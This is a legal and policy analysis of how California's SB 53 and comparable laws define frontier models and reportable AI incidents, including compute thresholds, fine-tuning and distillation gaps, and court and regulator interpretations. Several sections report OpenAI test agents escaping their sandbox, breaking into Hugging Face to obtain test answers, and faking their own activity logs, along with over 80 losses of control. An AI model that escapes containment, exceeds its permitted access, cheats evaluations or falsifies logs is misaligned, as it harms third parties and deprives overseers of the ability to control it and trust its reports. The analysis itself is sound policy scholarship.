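Most duties under SB 53 concern a risk, so a company has to apply the definition before there are any victims to count. It has to judge whether a disaster of that size is "foreseeable and material". Several other terms have obvious borderline cases.

- "Materially contribute": a model corrects one mistake in a terrorist's plan, which might have worked anyway.
- "Expert-level assistance": a model gives the advice of a good graduate student, but not of a leading specialist.
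- "Meaningful human oversight": an employee approves an agent's actions in batches of 500 without reading them.
- "Single incident": a malicious program spreads through 200 companies over three weeks.
- "Substantially similar form": a model combines facts from forty published papers into one set of instructions. The law exempts information that is already public in such a form.

Even the $1 billion figure depends on the method used to value losses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines property as "tangible or intangible", so stolen data can count towards the total, but someone has to estimate its value. A hospital might value its patient records at the cost of restoring them, while the patients might value them at what a blackmailer could charge. Legislators excluded falls in a company's share price late in the drafting.

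The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also complained about vagueness, in a letter that the September analysis quotes. They objected to the whistleblower rule, which protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger". They wanted a bright line because people in research may disagree about what is risky, but legislators kept the wording.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

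The law's most precise number, 10^26 computing operations, determines which models it covers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The number is therefore a boundary in California but only a presumption in Europe. California's law would not cover a model that needed only 5 × 10^24 operations but turned out to be excellent at hacking, while European regulators could still classify it as a systemic risk on other evidence. An expert group that advised Newsom after the veto, quoted in the September analysis, lists some of that evidence, including test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert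 the regulator to a model below the threshold. This makes Europe's definition more flexible, but a developer below 10^25 can't be sure that it is exempt.

Even with a precise boundary, someone must decide what to count. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, describes two problems. One concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can adapt them. SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning (adapting a model with further training) together with that used for the original training run.

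In an invented example, an open-weight model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a travel company uses another 10^22 to teach it to answer customers' questions. The company has added less than 0.01% to the computing used, but the total is over the limit, so its customer-service model appears to be a frontier model. If the company has more than $500 million in revenue, it might then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Curl's real example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Alibaba did not disclose how much computing went into Qwen, so a company that builds on it may not know whether its own model is over the limit, and the regulator may not know either.

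Another part of the law, however, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing to train the model. The travel company used only 10^22 operations, so on this reading it is exempt. That seems sensible, but the same reading exempts every company that builds a powerful product on someone else's model. Curl worries that application developers such as Cursor, which sells a programming assistant, could offer abilities close to the frontier with little oversight.

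Under SB 1047, fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, so the travel company would easily have been exempt. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill also counted a "hazardous capability" even if it emerged only after release, once outside experts had fine-tuned the model. SB 53 has neither provision, so it is less precise on fine-tuning than the bill it replaced.

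Curl suggests counting all the computing but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. He admits that this definition is also ambiguous. It would exempt Airbnb but lead to arguments over what counts as "substantial".

The other problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 2 × 10^25. The student may be nearly as capable, but it used only a fifth of the computing needed to count as a frontier model. Curl warns that a developer could train a large teacher, release only the student, and escape the law.

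A company that trained both models would escape the law only partly. It would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, so it would have to manage the risks of using the teacher internally. But the law would not require it to publish a report on the student, the model that outsiders use. The gap is wider if a second company trains the student on answers collected from the first company's model, because the second company may never have trained a frontier model.

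Curl proposes adding the teacher's computing to the student's, which gives 3.2 × 10^26 in the example and closes the gap. But this rule could also classify a small spelling-correction program as a frontier model if the program learned from the same teacher. Counting more computing helps the definition cover more dangerous models, but it also brings in more harmless ones.

### The breach, element by element

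Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agents responsible were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to, but the attack injured nobody.

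SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering them. Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, find that three do not apply:

- access to a model's parameters without permission, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury

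These are the precise parts of the definition, and applying them gave a clear result. Arnold and Llerena think the threshold is far too high for a basic report, since the public would almost certainly hear that an AI model had killed 50 people even if no one filed one.

The remaining category concerns a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It has three elements, all of which must be present.

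Deception is the first. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they might have been using every available means to solve the task, and an AI agent's intent is hard to determine. The evidence for deception has since become stronger. In late August METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Falsifying a log comes close to the ordinary meaning of deception.

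The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, and there is no sign that it planned for an attack on a real company. A test of hacking ability therefore probably doesn't trigger the exclusion.

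Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. The financial harm was limited, and a break-in at one company falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They accept that autonomous hacking makes a model potentially more dangerous, but most improvements in ability do too.

A reasonable argument on the other side is that California's definition names three routes to catastrophe, and the breach was a small example of two of them. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no apparent human direction, and they evaded their developer's control. But the law doesn't specify how far a risk must rise for the increase to be material. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by an AI agent at 1 in 1,000 before the breach and at 1 in 500 after learning of it. Their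 estimate would have doubled but would still be small, so two lawyers could accept both figures and disagree about whether the increase was material.

A breach must meet all three elements to be reportable, so the category is narrower than it looks. If a lawyer thought each element was 60 percent likely to be met, and the three were independent, the chance that the breach was reportable would be about 22 percent.

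Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular in practice. A developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or revealed a greater risk, until somebody has investigated it. Reporting is supposed to start the investigation, but under SB 53 the developer has no duty to report until it knows the answer.

### What the earlier wording would have caught

Legislators had considered broader definitions of a reportable incident. SB 1047 defined it as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of technical controls. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted any loss of control that cost someone money or damaged their property. It also counted a model deceiving its developer, without requiring proof that this increased catastrophic risk.

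| Text | What the breach seems to satisfy | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested, and failed controls | Whether the incident increased the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Damage to another company, in any amount | Whether OpenAI had lost control in the legal sense |
| SB 53, as enacted | Deception outside a test designed to elicit it, if the logs are enough | Whether the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk |

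Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it offered several ways to trigger a report. This is plausible but not certain, since SB 1047 required an increase in risk, and an incident can reveal that a model is dangerous without making a disaster more likely. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would more likely have covered the breach. A company whose agents leave a closed environment and attack a third party has lost control of them on almost any reading, and the victim at least had to pay for the cleanup.

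By September, legislators had removed "damage to rights in money or property" from the loss-of-control category and added the condition about catastrophic risk to the deception category. According to the September analysis, they limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", among other changes made to address opposition concerns. The law's findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, and the drafters had written wording that covered such an event but gave it up to get a bill the governor would sign. This weakens the idea that the numbers failed because nobody could foresee what AI agents would do.

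Gluck's summary of the enacted law includes the removed words "loss of property" in the loss-of-control category, although the official text does not. The Hugging Face breach would look reportable to a compliance officer who relied on that summary.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His remark does not identify which requirement the breach failed to meet, and he made it before METR published its findings about the logs. A spokesperson later defended the narrow scope, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

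The office has a point. It must review every report a developer files, and AI companies have the same security problems as other large companies, such as stolen laptops and leaked passwords. If it had to read about all of these, it might overlook the one that mattered. But in this case the AI company's own agents were the attackers, which is rare enough that a rule could cover such attacks without also covering stolen laptops.

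The duty is also light, since a report needs only the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light can have a broad trigger, while narrow categories suit more demanding disclosures. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. "Unexpected" is at least as vague as "deceptive", but a company that misjudges it and reports too much loses a few hours of staff time, so vagueness causes less harm here than it would in a rule about which models a company may release.

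The politicians disagree about what the episode proves. Newsom's office told Mission Local that he had signed SB 53 to deal with frontier AI and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener called the law "meaningful and impactful" in a July interview with KQED, but added that the work was unfinished. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no company had reached the reporting thresholds when the law passed, which means legislators had knowingly set them above anything that had happened so far. She thought it unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

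Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for both bills, thinks that besides reporting, SB 1047 could have led to mandatory outside audits and a duty to take more precautions, which could have helped prevent such incidents. On its own, a better definition of a reportable incident might have helped the state learn about the breach sooner but would have done little to stop it.

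### Amending the definition after the miss

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It would define such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

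This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk. Because it uses "could," the state would not have to prove what the agents took. But the proposal is fitted closely to that incident and might miss others. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files might not qualify, because it would not have compromised confidential information. An agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring and never touched another company would not qualify either. A day before OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The proposed definition might also miss that escape, because posting to a public site does not bypass anyone's security. Diplomats had the same problem with the chemical weapons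 treaty, when their new entries for Novichok agents proved incomplete within three months.

OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session, and The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Calvin welcomed the request anyway, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

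The yearly review that SB 53 requires does not address this problem, because it covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". California's Department of Technology conducts the review and must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise the legislature, although Curl writes that it can update the definition of a frontier model. Legislators had planned to let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but they removed that power in the September amendments. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a state agency to reset the computing limits every year, although the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum training cost.

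For the three definitions it does review, the department has to balance conflicting aims listed in AGORA's copy of the law. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A threshold based on computing power meets the first two aims well. Capability tests would track the danger more closely, but a developer can run them only once the model exists. Neither is easy to verify from outside, since companies can keep their training figures secret as easily as their test results.

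The state also learns mainly from reports that satisfy the existing definition. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the definition excludes breaches like the one at Hugging Face, the summary may contain little that would help legislators improve the definition. Members of the public can report incidents too, though the office doesn't have to review these reports, and large developers must send it confidential summaries of the risks they find in their internal use of models. But the Hugging Face breach became public because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain it. KQED points out that nobody in government knows how often a model has escaped at a company that kept quiet.

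New York may show whether a regulator can do better with the same words. According to Gluck, the RAISE Act gives regulators direct power to make rules. The state's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports, which a developer must file within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That standard should reduce the circularity that Arnold and Llerena describe, because a company would no longer need to be certain before reporting. The regulator could also publish examples, such as an agent that falsifies its logs during a hacking test, and explain whether they count as incidents. It probably could not drop the requirement of increased catastrophic risk, since that is in the statute.

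When a definition misses an event and is then revised, the term becomes more precise only if the revision settles cases that were previously unclear. Before July 2026, it was unclear whether SB 53 covered an agent that escaped during a hacking test. The state's answer, that it did not, made the term slightly more precise, if other officials follow it, but made the law no better at catching what legislators feared. An amendment that changed the answer to yes could improve the law a great deal while leaving the term about as precise as before. OpenAI's wording would also make the term more precise, because it would replace three disputed elements with a test that investigators could mostly apply using computer records.

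Optimists can fairly claim that the first serious miss led to a specific proposal within six weeks, and from a company that the law binds. The diplomats who worked on defining aggression were much slower. But this miss did little harm. If the first event to expose a gap had killed 40 people, it would also have fallen below California's threshold for deaths, although the separate category for loss of control might have covered it.

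People who would keep the terms open predicted that definitions with numbers would miss some of the events they were written for, and they were partly right. The death and damage figures excluded the breach from one category, and the equally precise requirement of injury excluded it from two more. But the deception category has no number of its own, and a willing official could have read it to cover the breach. Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether it applied, and the state chose the narrow reading. An open term helps only if whoever applies it is willing to use the discretion it allows, and California gave that job to an emergency office with no power to issue rules on what the term means.

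## Do rulings accumulate, and who makes them?

California's emergency office gave almost no reasons why the Hugging Face breach wasn't reportable, so its interpretation is little help in deciding the next case. Courts normally publish their reasons, and the optimistic view depends on later judges following them. Judges have made some vague terms much clearer this way, but have failed with others after years of trying. They have barely started on terms for AI capability, because companies have interpreted their own thresholds and prosecutors have relied on older laws.

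### Four rulings that did not converge

The Armed Career Criminal Act is a US federal law that lengthens sentences for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. When the Supreme Court heard the cases below, the Act raised the sentence from at most ten years to at least fifteen. Its definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added a residual clause for any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else.

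The Court interpreted this clause four times in as many years.

| Case | Crime | Covered? | How the Court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary | Yes | Compared the risk with that of the most similar listed crime |
| *Begay* (2008) | Repeated drunk driving | No | Also required the crime to be "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | No | Used the *Begay* test, and statistics that showed no violence in 160 such cases |
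| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing the police in a car | Yes | Returned to comparing risks and mostly set the *Begay* test aside |

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the justices had to decide whether the clause covered possession of a short-barrelled shotgun. They called their attempts to interpret the clause a "failed enterprise", struck it down as unconstitutionally vague, and overruled *James* and *Sykes*.

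The rulings did not converge because judges had to estimate two unknown quantities, how risky a crime was and how much risk was "serious". The Court's method required them to assess the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, not of what the defendant had done. An ordinary burglar might break into an empty house by day or an occupied one at night, and the risk is very different. The listed crimes were supposed to indicate how much risk was serious, but they are not equally dangerous. An answer for drunk driving therefore did not help a judge classify car chases, and the Court kept changing its test to fit the next crime.

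Lower courts had applied the clause to many crimes by then, but this frequent use, which is very important in Kaplow's model, did not settle the term's meaning.

Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, thought the Court could have saved the clause by asking how dangerous the defendant's actual conduct had been. The majority rejected this reading of the Act but said it saw no general problem with laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to real conduct.

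A developer that assesses a new model under SB 53 is in much the same position as the judges were, because nobody has misused the model yet. It has to imagine a typical attacker and then decide whether the risk is "material". A court that reviewed the developer's safeguards after an accident would have real conduct to examine, so its rulings would probably be more consistent, but the law is supposed to prevent the accident in the first place.

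### What "solely automated" came to mean

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are "based solely on automated processing". The law left unclear how small a human role could be before a decision counted as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an automated decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could have avoided the duty to explain, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA claimed not to have decided anything.

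Suppose one bank rejects 98 percent of applicants with a low score and another rejects 55 percent. The score now clearly counts as a decision at the first bank. The second bank is a new borderline case, because the Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score. The Court still settled the most common arrangement, in which a low score almost always means a refusal.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that a company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but the company might show how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that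 the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

These rulings build on each other in a way the American ones did not. The first settles which company has made a decision, and the second settles what that company has to explain. The Court was also interpreting procedures, which leave records, and did not have to decide how much danger is too much. Its answers bind every court in the EU.

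The United Kingdom, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, changed the wording by statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of someone's personal data. A minister can make regulations that declare whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

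"Meaningful" is as vague here as in "meaningful human control", but regulators had already made it somewhat more specific. European data protection authorities had advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK regulator's guidance on AI adds that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and not routinely apply it.

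California's definition of catastrophic risk contains a similar phrase, "meaningful human oversight". An employee who approves an agent's actions in batches of 500 without reading them would fail the British and European tests. A California judge could borrow that reasoning but would not have to, since the European rules protect individuals from unfair decisions and the California law is about disasters. Judges will probably make terms about human oversight precise sooner than capability thresholds, because they can examine what the human did.

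### One passage, two readings

SB 53 binds each large developer to its own safety framework, so a passage the company wrote can become a legal duty. When people dispute what the passage means, somebody has to interpret it.

The first public dispute began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

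The two sides read the requirement differently.

- Midas Project: a model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs the safeguards.
- OpenAI: a model needs them only if it reaches High "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and gave its own reading in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

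This is an ambiguity in the strict sense, and a court could settle it in one sentence. But the outcome for GPT-5.3-Codex also depends on a vague term, "long-range autonomy". If the model had it, OpenAI needed the safeguards on either reading. OpenAI said the model did not, based on "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. If a court ruled in OpenAI's favour on the wording, it would therefore still have to decide how much autonomy counts as long-range, which is a harder question.

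A framework written by a company and enforced by the state resembles both a contract and a law that imposes penalties, and the general legal rules for interpreting the two conflict here. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading, but they often interpret an unclear law that imposes penalties in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI's.

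The timing of OpenAI's explanation is also a problem. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing to publish if the safety report only clarified the old text. But if the report changed the text, accepting it as a clarification would let a company excuse almost any departure from its framework by reinterpreting it on the day of a release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule beforehand.

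OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53 for such a violation, so the Midas Project could not bring the question before a judge by suing for penalties itself.

### The missing risk tiers

The watchdog's second complaint, in September, was simpler. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6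 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It alleged at least three violations of the law during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

If the May document contains promises, OpenAI owed the public a tier for each danger. If it only describes how existing practices meet the law, an assessment under the older framework might be enough. This second reading is hard to defend for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for it. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to follow the published framework.

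A court could decide this complaint without interpreting any capability term, because it would only need to determine whether OpenAI had promised to assign tiers and whether it did so. A win for the Midas Project might force OpenAI to publish a tier for Astra's loss-of-control risk, but OpenAI would still choose the tier, and a dispute about that choice would need another case.

As far as is known, the Attorney General has made no public finding on either complaint. His office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. It was also monitoring whether AI companies generally comply with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

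### What California pleaded

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

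SB 53 could still play a part, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks almost any other law. The state could therefore use a violation of SB 53 to prove its first claim. Some of the alleged facts would fit, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework. But the penalties reported so far are $2,500 per violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, rather than the $1 million available under SB 53. This suggests that SB 53 is at most a supporting argument.

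The older laws are also safer for a prosecutor. California judges have spent decades deciding what is misleading or a nuisance, and how to count violations. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, an appeal court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson because it counted misleading communications as separate violations. No court has interpreted "foreseeable and material risk" in SB 53, so a prosecutor who relied on it would give OpenAI's lawyers a new term to contest. The UN Security Council made a similar choice when it avoided the word "aggression" in responding to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

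Others who have acted over the breach have done the same. In August, fifteen attorneys general from other states, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop certain hacking tests. They cited consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which contain no threshold for dangerous capability. In November, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as Bonta's first claim. It mainly argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and know they cannot. The groups may never get a ruling on that argument, because private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they lost money or property.

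Rulings may therefore accumulate, but mostly on terms that were reasonably clear before anyone applied them to AI.

### Could a judgment define a capability term?

A judge could decide Bonta's case without settling how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. On the first claim, the court would ask whether OpenAI's statements about testing were likely to mislead people. On the second, it would weigh the harm from OpenAI's conduct against the usefulness of that conduct.

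Three findings could still affect the AI laws indirectly.

One is about what OpenAI could foresee. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness. If a judge agreed, lawyers could cite the decision when arguing about what "foreseeable" means in SB 53. The comparison would be imperfect, because foreseeing that agents might break into a company is much easier than foreseeing a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes.

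Another is about deception. The state accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state proved that the Hugging Face agents had done this, its emergency office would have one fewer reason to treat such a breach as unreportable, but the breach would still have to meet the condition about increased catastrophic risk.

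The last is about loss of control. OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. To count them, someone at the company had to decide what qualifies as a loss of control. An agent that attacks another company presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether an agent qualifies if it opens a forbidden web page and then stops. IBTimes UK notes that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says that OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. If the state obtained that information, regulators would have dozens of real cases on which to test a definition.

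Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits in the suit. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, or the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. An order could serve a similar purpose to interpreting a term, though neither outcome would be an interpretation. If a judge required OpenAI to check its agents' activity every hour, for example, the company would have a precise rule in place of "adequate" monitoring. The order would bind only OpenAI, though other developers might adopt the same practice to avoid being sued.

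A settlement could prevent most of this. Myrow observes that court cases reveal what happens inside technology companies only if the parties do not settle before trial. Even a full judgment would have limited authority, because California trial court decisions do not bind other judges and only a published appeal court decision would.

OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If that is right, the case may produce a ruling on one company's promises even though all of the developers face the same legal problem. No court had ruled on any of the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

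### Guidance from Brussels

The European Union has a better mechanism for producing interpretations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must accept or reject that argument, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

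Each dispute could therefore end in a public, reasoned decision about "high-impact capabilities". As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet issued one. Four months is too short to conclude much, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has already made progress through guidance. In July 2025, it addressed when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for it, a question that SB 53 handles badly. The company generally becomes responsible if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A travel company that spends 10^22 operations adapting a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train is far below the limit of 4 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original took, the guidance sets the limit at a third of a fixed figure, so the company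 can still check whether it is over the limit.

As with the aviation regulator's one-in-a-billion figure, an agency put a convenient number on a legal term and left room for judgement. The Commission chose one third because it needed a workable line. It acknowledged that it might change the figure and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the number defines who is responsible for a model, not how capable a model must be to endanger the public.

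### An expert panel for AGI

Parties can also use a private contract to appoint someone to interpret a term. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI under agreements that would limit Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

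It is unclear how to measure "most". Suppose a system outperforms people in 60 percent of occupations, which account for only 40 percent of all wages. It outperforms people at most work if each occupation counts equally, but not if occupations are weighted by wages. Someone would also have to decide whether a system outperforms a human accountant if it makes fewer errors but costs five times as much.

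OpenAI's board could originally decide when the company had reached AGI, and declaring it could cost Microsoft a lot of money. News reports in 2024 described a further agreement between the companies that tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit. Accountants could apply that test, but a very profitable search engine might pass it, while a highly capable system might fail because OpenAI gave it away.

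In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. This was promising because it took the decision away from the company that would benefit from it. A panel with access to the model could have produced the first outside ruling on a capability term with real money at stake.

But in April 2026 the companies made the question much less important by replacing a term that neither could define with fixed dates. They announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress, subject to a cap, and that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Before this change, OpenAI had never publicly submitted a declaration to the panel.

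That solution works for a contract about money, since a date can divide profits as well as any other criterion. It would not work for a safety law, because a date cannot show whether a model is dangerous and the public cannot renegotiate the threshold with the developer.

### How many interpretations, and how fast?

An authoritative interpretation of a capability term would have to come from someone other than the developer, include public reasons, and be binding in later cases. No decision so far appears to meet all three conditions.

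| Decision | Who made it | Public reasons? | Binding on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an adapted model makes a company responsible, July 2025 | European Commission | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex needs no extra safeguards, February 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face breach not reportable, August 2026 | California's emergency office | Hardly any | No |
| Astra is Critical for cybersecurity, September 2026 | OpenAI | Yes | No |

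On a strict count, there are therefore no rulings. A looser count would include the Commission's guidance, though it is more about responsibility than danger. Both decisions that applied a capability threshold to a model were made by the company that had written the threshold.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 and first classified one as Critical on 1 September, just under seven months later. The table compares that interval with the time courts have needed.

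| Process | Time | Number of seven-month intervals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first High to its first Critical | 7 months | 1 |
| SCHUFA, from the German court's referral to the ruling | 26 months | About 4 |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria, from referral to ruling | 35 months | 5 |
| Armed Career Criminal Act, from *James* to *Johnson* | 98 months | 14 |
| California's lead paint case, from filing to the main appeal ruling | About 212 months | About 30 |

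Local governments in California also used public nuisance law when they sued companies in 2000 for having promoted lead paint for homes. They won at trial in 2013 and largely won on appeal in 2017. Bonta's suit could move much faster, especially if OpenAI prefers to settle, but an appeal ruling within seven months would be extraordinary.

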